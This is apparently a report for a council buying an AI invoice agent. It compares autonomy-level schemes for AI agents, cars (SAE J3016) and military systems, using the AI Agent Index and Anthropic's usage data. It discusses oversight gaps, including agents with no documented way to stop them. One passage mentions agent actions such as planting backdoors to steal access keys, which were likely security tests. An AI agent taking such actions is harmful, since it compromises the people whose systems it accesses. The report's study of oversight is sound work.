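A council could look for a product's level in the 2025 AI Agent Index. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, including a level from the user-role scheme. They used documentation, company websites, demonstrations and published papers. Where they could, they opened accounts to look at the interfaces, but they didn't run experiments on the products. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the drafts and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries.

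The paper summarises the levels by type of product, but the summary doesn't always match the individual entries. Two examples are the AI Agent Index's pages on *ChatGPT Agent* and *Copilot Agents*.

| Type of agent | Number | Levels in the summary | Levels in one entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 1 to 3 | ChatGPT Agent: 2 to 4 |
| Browser | 5 | 4 to 5 | Perplexity Comet: 4 to 5 |
| Enterprise, during design | 13 | 1 to 2 | Microsoft Copilot agents: 1 to 2 |
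| Enterprise, once deployed | 13 | 3 to 5 | Microsoft Copilot agents: 2 to 4 |

The split for enterprise products matters most to the council. An employee building an agent on one of these platforms chooses its triggers, actions and limits, sometimes with AI assistance. After that, the agent may start work whenever an email arrives or a record changes, with no person involved. HubSpot's Breeze agents are at levels 1 to 3 during design and level 5 when triggered automatically. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but an automatically triggered agent can work in the background without it. A seller could demonstrate the design screen, accurately describe it as level 2, and leave the council with an agent that runs at level 5.

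The summary is also based on fewer products than the table might suggest. For the chat range, Staufer and colleagues cite Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, which wait for the user's next message. They name two of the five browser agents as giving users no way to get involved while the agent works, and list six of the 13 enterprise platforms as examples of high autonomy after deployment.

Many entries have a range of levels because one product can work in several ways. With ChatGPT Agent, the user can take over and hand back control, which is typical of level 2. The agent can also ask for feedback, as at level 3, and in some cases it continues if nobody answers, as at level 4. The range describes the product fairly, but a buyer couldn't record it on a procurement form with space for only one number.

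The annotator who assessed Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, never saw it ask for approval and couldn't decide between levels 4 and 5, according to the AI Agent Index. A few test purchases might have settled the question, but the ban on experiments ruled them out.

Some products don't fit even level 5, the highest level, where the user is supposed to have an emergency off switch. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the agents, including Breeze, IBM's watsonx and the automation platform n8n. These agents may have off switches, but a buyer relying on the documents couldn't assume so.

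### What the companies disclose

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, and more than half of those (135) were safety fields. Enterprise agents had 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. The council is therefore choosing from the category with the least safety information.

Developers didn't reliably disclose more about agents with higher autonomy. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page counts 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy". Nine of them had no published safety evaluations of their own. The other four, ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, were the only products in the index with such evaluations, and all come from companies that also make the underlying models. Of the 30 products in the index, 25 had no published results from internal safety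 tests and 23 had no information about outside testing.

Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had it in just one. An empty field means the annotators found nothing public, so a company may have run tests without publishing the results. The agent's level doesn't include those results, but the council could ask the company for them.

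### Whether another rater would agree

Kevin Feng, the lead author of the user-role scheme, was one of the seven people who annotated the Index. The paper doesn't identify who assigned the autonomy levels. Each annotator handled certain fields across all the products, which helps with consistency but means that most of the levels may reflect one person's interpretation. Feng's involvement probably made the ratings more faithful to the scheme, but it also makes them weaker evidence that a council IT officer with the same documents would assign the same levels.

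Staufer and colleagues report agreement between annotators only for the Index as a whole, not separately for the autonomy levels. At least one other annotator reviewed every entry, and the team discussed and resolved discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields, or just under 3%. This low rate is weak evidence of agreement on autonomy levels, because the fields include easy ones such as the developer's name and the price, and a reviewer is unlikely to object to a range as wide as "1 to 4". The team also doesn't report a statistic that allows for agreement by chance.

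Evidence from related ratings is mixed. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated how much human involvement different work tasks would need. At least two experts rated each task, and extra reviews kept their scores from differing too widely. Agreement was still only 0.511 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the experts were rating tasks, not products, and judging what is feasible may be harder than describing an existing agent.

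*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) tested agreement on a scale that grades how well a developer has engineered an agent. AI judges rated 30 public agents from their code and documentation, and fixed rules turned the ratings into one of eight levels. When the judges saw the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results were the same, but when the evidence changed, only 11 of 22 were. The numbers may not carry over, because the judges were AIs and the scale doesn't measure autonomy. The pattern is still a warning for the council, because its IT officer, the seller's product manager and an outside auditor will rarely have the same files.

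Unlike the Index, Naik and colleagues' scheme also requires evidence from actual runs before an agent can get above the second of its seven "stripes," however good the agent's documentation is. A similar rule for autonomy levels would require a seller to show the agent stopping for approval before claiming that it does.

### How users change the level

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but the user can switch to automatic approval. The sample entry in the Index rates the product from level 1 to level 4, depending largely on the mode.

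Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how often people make that switch. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time, so customers were running the same product at quite different levels. Anthropic thinks the increase reflects growing trust, along with users adjusting the default to suit themselves. Selection could also explain some of the difference. All these users had signed up after mid-September 2025, and people who reach 750 sessions in a few months may have wanted a more independent agent from the start.

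Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That's plausible, and a level based only on approvals would miss that shift. But many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Software is also unusually easy to supervise, Anthropic points out, because people can test code before they release it, but the council can't try out a payment in the same way.

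The agent itself affects how independently it works. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It didn't jump when new models came out, so better models probably weren't the only cause.

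Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls made by agents that its customers had built. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending a message. Claude classified each call from its context. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or an approval requirement, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there wasn't one. Human involvement was less common on harder tasks, falling from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

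Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, but a buyer can't infer from this how often a whole job includes an irreversible call. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may edit files dozens of times in one job. If the council's agent makes 25 calls to process an invoice and only the last one sends money, just 4% of its calls are hard to reverse, but every invoice it pays involves one.

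Claude also scored the risk and autonomy of each call from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. The two scores could differ widely. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while automatically sending meeting reminders scored 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, which seems low for an agent that moves money. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and it suspects that many of the riskiest actions, such as planting backdoors to steal access keys, were security tests. The risk scores are Claude's estimates of what could go wrong, so they don't show which agents caused losses.

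Anthropic concludes that autonomy is "not a fixed property of a model or system". It depends on the model's behaviour, the product's design and the user's supervision, so tests before deployment can't fully describe it. This is a serious problem for any certificate a developer obtains before the sale. Anthropic also advises governments not to require human approval of every action. It has a commercial interest in that advice, but its data show that many users turn such approvals off when they can.

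How much an agent does on its own also varies with the user's expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made around 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude rated each person's expertise from the transcript. An instruction from a novice typically set off about five actions, and one from an expert about 12. The gap appeared in every kind of work Anthropic examined.

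These were interactive coding sessions, whereas the council's agent would mostly start work when an invoice arrived. But if staff could also give it instructions, a senior accountant might set off a much longer chain of actions than a temporary clerk would with the same product and settings. The autonomy certificate would cover the model, prompts, tools and environment, but not the person giving instructions.

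## Driving automation levels and their critics

Most autonomy scales for AI agents are based on the driving levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. Carmakers, regulators and journalists have used these levels for over a decade. SAE, an association of engineers in the car, truck and aerospace industries, issued the first edition in January 2014. It largely adopted the levels of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added one at the top. The current edition, written jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is 41 pages long and contains many qualifications that people omit when they quote the levels. Several published criticisms concern those qualifications.

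### How J3016 divides up driving

J3016 splits what it calls the "dynamic driving task" between a person and a system. This task consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other road users. It doesn't include choosing a destination or deciding when to leave.

A feature counts as driving automation only if it does its share of the driving continuously. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so a car with no other driving feature is at Level 0. A car with only old-fashioned cruise control is also at Level 0, because the system holds a speed without reacting to traffic.

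| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
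| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

For the person in the driver's seat, the biggest change comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its own speed, but the person is still driving and has to supervise the whole time. At Level 3 the system does the entire driving task, so the person can stop supervising but must respond to an alert. SAE International compares the alert to a fire alarm, which people can notice without monitoring it.

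Fallback is the response when something fails or the car leaves its operating conditions. Either the person resumes driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a stable stop, called a "minimal risk condition". At Level 3 the person is responsible for fallback, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it signals the person to take over. At Level 4 the system must be able to stop safely by itself whenever necessary. A feature that can pull over only when the road has a clear shoulder is still Level 3.

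The operating conditions, or "operational design domain", are the roads, weather, speeds and times of day for which the manufacturer designed the feature. One vehicle might work only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. What a level means depends heavily on these limits. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed courses have been at Level 4 for decades, and SAE considers them technically easier to build than a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather. Level 5 has no such limits, but it covers only conditions that a typically skilled human driver could manage, so a Level 5 car could still pull over in a white-out snowstorm.

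### What the number describes

The levels apply to individual features, and one car may have features at several levels. It might offer Level 1 adaptive cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. Its level at any moment depends on which feature is on.

SAE International therefore recommends against the phrase "automated vehicle", but people routinely apply the level to the whole car. Božović's August 2026 Engadget article, *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, does so in its headline. This is only slightly misleading for a robotaxi, because a vehicle built only for driverless trips has effectively the same level as its driving feature. It would be more misleading for a family car whose only Level 4 feature was parking.

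The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do. According to SAE, no set of tests could conclusively verify the level of an automated driving feature. A Level 3 feature remains at Level 3 even if the person behind the wheel falls asleep. A Level 5 feature that encounters a road it can't handle doesn't automatically drop to Level 4. A prototype designed for Level 4 is at Level 4 even during road tests, when a test driver supervises it constantly.

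Feng, McDonald and Zhang also start from an AI agent's design, but their proposed test can give an agent a lower level for performing badly. SAE avoids that problem by not testing, so a buyer has to take the manufacturer's word for the level.

SAE also denies that a higher level is better. It describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers name categories and don't rank them. It adds that nobody should call a feature unsafe merely because it doesn't meet the definition of Level 4. But the levels are in order of how much the system does. With each step up, the system takes on more of the driving or works in more places, and SAE's own account of how it adapted the German levels mentions "a step-wise progression". SAE is more convincing when it denies that the levels are in order of safety or technical sophistication.

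### Meeting the definition without being safe

Philip Koopman, who works on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts that J3016 isn't a safety standard. But he argues in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) that a car doing only the minimum for Level 2 or Level 3 is unlikely to be safe.

Koopman's concern at Level 2 is driver attention. The system may miss an obstacle, so the driver has to keep watching, and people do this badly, especially when the automation is good. J3016 mentions that monitoring the driver can be useful but doesn't require it. Koopman would require monitoring that demonstrably keeps drivers attentive, though in 2021 he thought it was too early to tell which technology could do that.

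At Level 3, Koopman worries about the handover. The person may be absorbed in a film when the system fails, and may have only a few seconds to take over. If another part of the car breaks in an "evident" way, there may be no warning. Koopman points out that many drivers don't notice smoke pouring from their engine or a completely flat tyre. Even someone who feels a wheel come off in fast rush-hour traffic would probably hit another car before regaining control.

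He sees a few ways to make Level 3 safe. The manufacturer could monitor the person closely, though that person has even less to do than at Level 2. It could restrict the feature to situations such as slow traffic jams, where stopping in the lane is acceptable, and make sure the car detects every relevant failure and stops. Or it could build a Level 4 feature.

Koopman is slightly unfair about the warnings. A note to the Level 3 definition says the system should request help early enough for the person to respond appropriately, both when the system fails and when the car leaves its operating conditions. But the note doesn't specify how many seconds that requires, and according to another note, the person must notice a broken suspension part without the system's help. His argument therefore still holds for mechanical failures at Level 3 and for inattentive drivers at Level 2.

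SAE can correctly reply that J3016 imposes no requirements. Koopman's criticism therefore applies mainly to people who treat "Level 3" on a specification sheet as evidence of safety.

### Whether the levels cause accidents

*Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, blames the levels for fatal crashes. It comes from researchers who study how people work with automation in aviation and military operations. They describe Level 2 as "leftover allocation", in which designers automate whatever they can and leave the remaining tasks to the person. Those tasks include watching for hazards, deciding when to switch the system off, and then immediately taking over all the driving.

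Engineers have known since the 1950s that people can't monitor a machine well for long. A driver who only watches gradually loses track of the situation and, over months, loses skill. The driver then has to take over at the hardest moments, with little notice. The article compares this to a two-person team in which only one member has the instructions. The other has to finish the job if the first can't, and takes all the blame if the team fails.

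This matters in court because a designer may be liable for an accident that was foreseeable. If scientists knew that a design leads to a certain kind of crash, the manufacturer can't simply reply that the driver should have paid attention.

The research on monitoring is good evidence that such crashes are foreseeable, but there is much less evidence that the levels cause them. A carmaker that had never heard of J3016 could leave drivers the same awkward set of tasks, and SAE set out to describe what the industry was already doing. The article doesn't compare manufacturers that used the levels with any that didn't. The levels may have made a poor division of labour look respectable, but that would be hard to show.

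The researchers also complain that the levels describe only what the machine can do. This fits the names, such as "partial driving automation", but not the definitions, which list the person's duties at every level. However, the definitions contain little about cooperation, such as how the car should keep its driver informed or help with a sudden takeover.

### Defining a car by its driver

Brad Templeton, who worked on Google's self-driving car project, has nearly the opposite complaint. As Templeton argues in *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (2018), it makes no sense to define a robocar by what the human does in it. He compares this to defining the first cars by what the horse didn't do. (NHTSA is the US road safety regulator, which adopted SAE's levels.)

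Templeton also thinks that driver assistance and robocars are different technologies. Putting both on one numbered scale suggests that carmakers will gradually improve the first into the second, and he suspects that this belief makes drivers too confident in assistance systems. The order of development supports him, since a slow shuttle with no driver controls, which would be Level 4, reached the market before the first Level 2 system. SAE later added the language denying that the numbers are a ranking, partly at his urging, but he didn't think this was enough.

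He would move Levels 0 to 2 into a separate document and replace the higher levels with a short list of places where a robocar can drive, such as highways, fast city streets and slow city streets. This would suit robotaxi passengers, who never drive and mainly need to know where the car can take them.

It would still leave the human's role in the definitions, though. Templeton distinguishes driver assistance from robocars partly by whether a person must stay alert, and he needs a special category for cars that hand over control while moving. Anyone in a driver's seat has to know whether they are driving, so a vocabulary for private cars can hardly leave out the human's role.

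### The missing surroundings

Templeton's list of places also addresses a criticism that *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reports from earlier research. The criticism is that the scale encourages people to think that automation advances in a straight line and that more of it is always better, and that it hides how much a system depends on its roads, infrastructure and setting. A robotaxi on public streets and an airport shuttle behind barriers can both be at Level 4, although they have little else in common.

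SAE largely concedes the point about conditions. J3016 treats the division of driving between driver and system and the operating conditions as two separate axes, which it merges into one scale for simplicity. An accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 therefore needs both the level and the operating conditions, which SAE together calls a "usage specification".

The SAE standard has precise rules for who steers and who watches, but it only gives examples of the operating conditions, such as roads, weather and lighting. People also quote the level number and leave out the conditions, which take longer to explain. According to NIST, the US standards agency, an SAE working group began exploring a usage specification in 2024 that would describe the purpose and use of an automated vehicle.

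### Responsibility, law and misuse

The best defence of the levels is that people need to know who is driving. The first purpose SAE International gives for the standard is to clarify the human driver's role, and the second is to help settle the scope of laws and regulations. A statute on automated cars must distinguish a driver with some help from a passenger, and the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is a reasonable starting point.

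The roles J3016 assigns are technical, so it doesn't set the legal boundary. Lawmakers can also write rules without the level numbers, and they seem to need one or two clear boundaries more than six levels. Templeton recalls that Nevada's first robocar law exempted driver assistance systems after carmakers insisted that the law had nothing to do with them. Kim and colleagues found that policymakers use the levels to explain automation to the public, but often switch to specific features and requirements when they write rules.

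Defenders can also blame much of the confusion on misuse. J3016 rules out fractional levels such as 2.5, and therefore marketing terms like "Level 2+". SAE also discourages the term "self-driving" because people use it to mean many different things. A reader who followed the document closely would avoid most of the mistakes critics complain about.

Even specialists can misapply SAE's definitions. In the Streetsblog op-ed *We're Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*, Koopman describes a survey that asked drivers to define a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle" and marked their answers against those definitions. The survey team, which included the market researcher J.D. Power and a vehicle technology consortium at MIT, accepted a description of Level 4 as correct, but in J3016 only Level 5 is "full" automation. Koopman asks what hope ordinary consumers have if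 such a team gets it wrong.

Kim and colleagues provide another example when they place lane keeping assistance at Level 1, although SAE excludes it by name because it intervenes only momentarily. They probably mean lane centring, which steers continuously and so qualifies.

Kim and colleagues partly excuse SAE on the grounds that it wrote the standard for experts. But SAE's guiding principles include being useful to the media and in public discourse, so widespread public misreading is a failure by SAE's own criteria. SAE was still clarifying the difference between Levels 3 and 4 seven years after the first edition, and SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists that clarification among the main changes.

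Car buyers may also hear about a level from sales staff or advertisements and then not find it in the owner's manual, which explains the driver's duties. Kim and colleagues checked the manuals of several Level 2 systems and found that manufacturers used their own product names instead of levels. Their other findings come from a three-hour workshop with seven European experts, some of whom stood in for ordinary drivers, so the workshop is weak evidence of how real buyers use the levels.

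### Plainer words for the same distinctions

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, keeps the levels but rewrites them for the public. In Smith's *Driving Automation Definitions*, anyone who has to pay attention is "still driving", however much the car helps. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it helps with both. At Level 3 the person isn't driving but will have to if the car asks, in order to stay safe. At Level 4 the person may have to drive to reach the destination, but not to stay safe. A Level 4 car with no controls for a driver won't be able to reach some destinations.

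This explains the difference between Levels 3 and 4 better than the standard does. At both levels the car may ask someone to drive, but only at Level 3 does safety depend on that person taking over.

Smith also treats the level and operating conditions together as the developer's promise to the public about what the feature can do. J3016 describes the level as the manufacturer's intention, which is hard for outsiders to dispute. It is easier to hold a developer to a promise than to an intention, but a promise isn't evidence that the feature works, and clearer wording won't make a bored driver more attentive.

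Koopman would replace the levels in public education with modes that separate responsibility for driving, for driving safely and for other aspects of safety. People could then see which of these responsibilities remain theirs without learning how engineers divide up steering and speed. He thinks any scheme for consumers must be clear from a single picture, and he couldn't write an accessible summary of J3016 himself. He considers the modes compatible with SAE's levels, so engineers could keep using J3016.

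Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, whose levels SAE adapted, has also switched from levels to modes when it addresses the public. As Kim and colleagues describe them, the driver is fully responsible in assisted mode. In automated mode, the car is responsible until it asks the driver to resume driving, and in autonomous mode it needs no driver. Kim and colleagues suggest a few such modes for the public and a more detailed scheme for experts that lists capability, operating conditions and human responsibility separately.

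New names may help only a little. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which people understood "assistive driving" better than "driver assistance", but the researchers found no ideal term for Levels 2, 3 or 4. The modes also keep the awkward arrangement in which a person can stop watching but must take over on request, and renaming it from "conditional" to "automated" gives that person no more time to react.

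### The 2021 edition is still current

Neither SAE nor ISO had published a new edition of the *Taxonomy and definitions* by September 2026. The British standards catalogue lists the ISO/SAE version (2021) as "Current, Under Review". The German standards body, DIN, lists a project to replace it that began in August 2023.

Other documents are filling some of the gaps. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025) extends the approach to heavy vehicles and again assigns the level to the feature in use. According to Connected Automated Driving's *Standards List*, ISO published a specification in October 2025 on driver readiness at Level 2, the subject of Koopman's first complaint. In January 2026, ISO registered a project called *Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems*, on judging these systems' safety records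 after deployment. The project uses the 2021 definitions to identify the systems but will need other evidence to assess their safety.

### Which criticisms apply to AI agents

Koopman's point about bare conformance also applies to AI agents. A seller could accurately place the council's invoice agent at level 4 of the user-role scheme because a clerk approves large payments, even if the clerk has no time to check them. The problem of leftover tasks applies too, because the agent would handle the routine invoices and leave the clerk with the large and confusing ones. The clerk would also get less everyday practice at reading invoices.

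Leaving operating conditions out of a level may matter even more for agents than for cars. Roads in different cities share lanes, signs and traffic lights, but two accounts departments may keep their records quite differently. A seller might have tested its agent on typed invoices with matching purchase orders, while the council receives handwritten ones from local builders, yet the agent's level would be the same in both places.

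The council could borrow two ideas from J3016 by asking the seller to describe each function separately and to state the conditions under which it works. The seller might answer, "Pays invoices up to $10,000 without approval if the purchase order and delivery note match." That is roughly a usage specification, and the council would learn little more from the level number.

Other parts of J3016 work only because driving is a single, familiar task. SAE can separate Level 2 from Level 3 by asking whether the system does all of the driving. There is no equivalent list of what makes up the whole task for an agent that pays invoices and also answers residents' letters.

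Agents also have no fixed set of controls. A driving system steers, accelerates and brakes, and its manufacturer can study what happens when it does any of these badly. But an administrator can connect an agent to a payroll system in a few minutes, and the agent could then do a new kind of damage at the same autonomy level.

The idea of a fallback is hard to transfer from cars to AI agents. An agent that can't match an invoice can usually leave it for later, so Koopman's worry about a driver with seconds to react mostly doesn't apply to office work. But stopping helps a car more reliably than it helps an agent. An agent that stops halfway through a payment run may leave the ledger wrong, and stopping doesn't recover money already sent to a fraudster.

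Templeton's claim that assistance and full automation are separate technologies is weak for agents, since Claude Code users, for example, can switch between approving every action and approving none. A car owner can't turn a Level 2 feature into a Level 4 one by changing a setting, so SAE can reasonably let the manufacturer's design determine the level. But the council can change its agent's level in an afternoon, without any engineering and without telling the seller.

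## Military autonomy levels and weapon categories

The US military had autonomy levels years before SAE published its levels for cars. In the 2000s, government laboratories drew up scales for drones and ground robots, but in 2012 the Pentagon's advisers recommended abandoning them. Later that year the Pentagon adopted a policy that sorts weapons into categories and requires senior officials to review weapons in some categories before development and again before troops can use them. Both attempts are relevant to the council because the Pentagon is a very large buyer of machines that act on their own.

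### Two scales for unmanned vehicles

*Metrics, Schmetrics!* (2002), by Bruce Clough, an engineer at the Air Force Research Laboratory, describes the laboratory's autonomous control levels, which run from 0 to 10. At level 0, a person flies the aircraft remotely. At level 1, the aircraft carries out a mission that people planned beforehand, and at level 2 it can change to another mission. At levels 3 and 4, it handles faults and unexpected events. From level 5 upwards, aircraft coordinate with one another, and near the top they form swarms that can interpret much of the battle around them. Raters assess how the aircraft observes, orients itself, decides and acts. These four functions resemble the ones that Parasuraman and colleagues graded.

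A single aircraft can hardly get past level 4, however well it flies, because the higher levels are about teamwork. That emphasis suited a laboratory planning research on swarms, but it wouldn't help someone who needed one aircraft to photograph a road.

From 2003, NIST led a working group that produced a more careful scheme, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). ALFUS scores three things separately. Mission complexity includes the number of subtasks and the decisions they require. Environmental difficulty includes terrain, weather and obstacles. Human independence depends on how much time and effort people have to put in. A robot that crosses an empty car park unaided could score the same for human independence as one that crosses a forest unaided, but much lower for environmental difficulty. The driving levels are often criticized for leaving out the surroundings, which ALFUS includes.

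The working group also wanted a single summary level from 0 to 10. To calculate one, somebody has to decide how much the difficulty of the environment should count relative to the complexity of the mission, and there is no obviously correct answer. ALFUS also has no separate score for the damage a mistake could do. Paying a $900 invoice and paying a $900,000 invoice could be equally complex missions in equally easy environments.

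### Why the Pentagon's advisers rejected levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) is best known for its advice to abandon levels of autonomy. The Pentagon had asked a task force of the Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, how the military could use autonomy more. The task force thought the military was neglecting proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing, partly because operators didn't trust the machines. It objected to levels because they led to poor designs, not because it wanted to slow the adoption of autonomy.

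The task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of autonomy levels and found them "not particularly helpful" to designers. It also called them counterproductive because they focus on the computer, when the result depends on how the computer and its operator work together. Engineers who treat a scale as a roadmap try to move the vehicle up a level, and they may add a function that works well in the expected situation but leaves the operator with no good way to handle an unexpected one.

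A vehicle may also operate at more than one level during a mission, although assigning it a level can imply that designers can build it to stay at one throughout. A drone might navigate by itself while a person decides where to point the camera, so it would be at two levels at once. The council's invoice agent also works at more than one level, since it pays small bills alone and asks about large ones.

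This last argument is the strongest, because anyone can check it by listing what a system does. The claim that levels caused bad designs is harder to assess. The task force based it on observations of practice, but its summary doesn't compare programmes that used levels with those that didn't. The military's rush to use unmanned systems in recent wars was another likely cause of the trouble. The autonomous technology in use had bypassed the formal test process, and troops often first learned to use it in combat.

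### Who decides, when, and at what cost

The task force proposed replacing autonomy levels with a framework for examining a design from three viewpoints. It offered the framework as a starting point for the Pentagon to refine.

Designers first consider who uses the system. One person operates the vehicle and its sensors, a team leader plans the mission and coordinates several vehicles, and a mission commander assesses the wider situation and prepares for contingencies. For each job, the designers list the mental tasks and assign each one to the person, the computer or both. Giving more autonomy to one part of the system makes coordination with the others more important.

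Next they consider how this division changes during the mission. A drone might follow its planned route alone but need help when the weather turns or a new target appears. The task force found that most of the effort had gone into the routine middle of a mission. It thought autonomy could also help at the start and end, and when plans change.

Finally, the designers examine five trade-offs in the performance of the whole system. Every design settles these somehow, even if nobody discusses them.

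| Trade-off | Possible benefit | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| The best result in expected situations, or resilience in others | More precise results in familiar situations | The system fails when conditions change |
| Efficient planning or thorough planning | Balanced use of computing power | The system is stuck with the wrong plan |
| Central control or distributed control | The right people can tailor the action | Coordination is costly |
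| A local view or a global view | A balance between area and detail | Too much data and slower decisions |
| Short-term goals or long-term goals | Trust, and risk management that suits the situation | Collaboration breaks down |

The Defense Science Board warned that ignoring these trade-offs could lead to higher staffing costs, avoidable civilian damage and failures that people blame on "human error". It linked more autonomous platforms to friendly-fire deaths, citing research on the Patriot air defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

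The council could use the framework without much change. It would ask what the clerk, the finance manager and the treasurer each decide, and whether that changes when a supplier switches banks or when everyone is on holiday in August. It might discover that a faster payment run leaves the clerk no time to stop a bad one. These answers are more useful than an autonomy level, but getting them takes several meetings, and they don't give a committee a number for ranking ten proposals.

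### After 2012

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) also recommended that the Pentagon use more autonomy and again recommended developing new ways to test it. Its tone was more urgent because commercial technology was advancing quickly and adversaries could buy it. It proposed ten example projects and made trust its central theme. Its table of contents lists no section on autonomy levels or the 2012 framework.

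Trust, in this study, has two parts. Designers have to build a system that is trustworthy for its intended missions. Once the system is in use, people must be able to tell whether it is still working reliably within its "envelope of competence", and to act if it isn't. The second part would matter to the council whenever its suppliers changed their invoices. An autonomy level can't provide this, because it is the same whether the agent is working well or badly.

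It's hard to say whether weapons buyers followed the Board's advice. There is little public evidence that acquisition programmes adopted the three viewpoints, and programme managers were free to ignore them because the Board only advises. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, issued four months after the 2012 report, has no numbered scale, but the report may not be the reason.

Evidence about other voluntary guidance isn't encouraging. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO asked officials from ten military AI projects about six principles in a 2021 Pentagon memo. Most teams had at least begun to follow them. But four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and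 three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage.

### The categories in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target. The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

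| Category | What the operator does | Example | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets | A munition that circles an area and attacks any radar it detects | Yes, with a few exceptions |
| Operator-supervised, a type of autonomous weapon | Watches, and can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | Yes, except for certain defensive uses |
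| Semi-autonomous | Selects the individual targets or specific groups of targets | A missile that homes in on a target the operator chose | No, if the weapon has no autonomous mode |

An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The operator has to be a person, unlike the "user" in the user-role scheme for AI agents.

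A semi-autonomous weapon may by itself find and track possible targets, alert the operator to them, decide when to fire and steer itself to the target. But if it loses contact with its operator, it must not choose new targets.

The categories also don't depend on how advanced the technology is. A simple gun with a radar may be autonomous, while a drone with the latest AI is semi-autonomous if a person must select the target. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) cites an official who said that not all autonomous weapons will use AI.

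Weapons that need a senior review get one before formal development and another before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The reviewers consider, among other things, whether the weapon works as intended, stays within a set area and time, and stops when an operator ends the attack. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but lawyers must still examine the weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons also need legal review and testing.

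Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against fast attacks are exempt from the senior review if they target only equipment. The exemption is understandable because nobody could approve each shot at a salvo of missiles. But it depends on what the operators mean to shoot at, and they can misidentify a target. A system like Patriot would probably qualify, although its mistakes in 2003 killed people in aircraft.

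Even people who build these weapons have misunderstood the rules. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes an army colonel working on drone defences who believed the policy forbade certain uses of autonomy that it in fact allowed without a senior review. The Pentagon responded to this kind of confusion by revising the policy in 2023. According to Breaking Defense, the revision added a full-page flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits.

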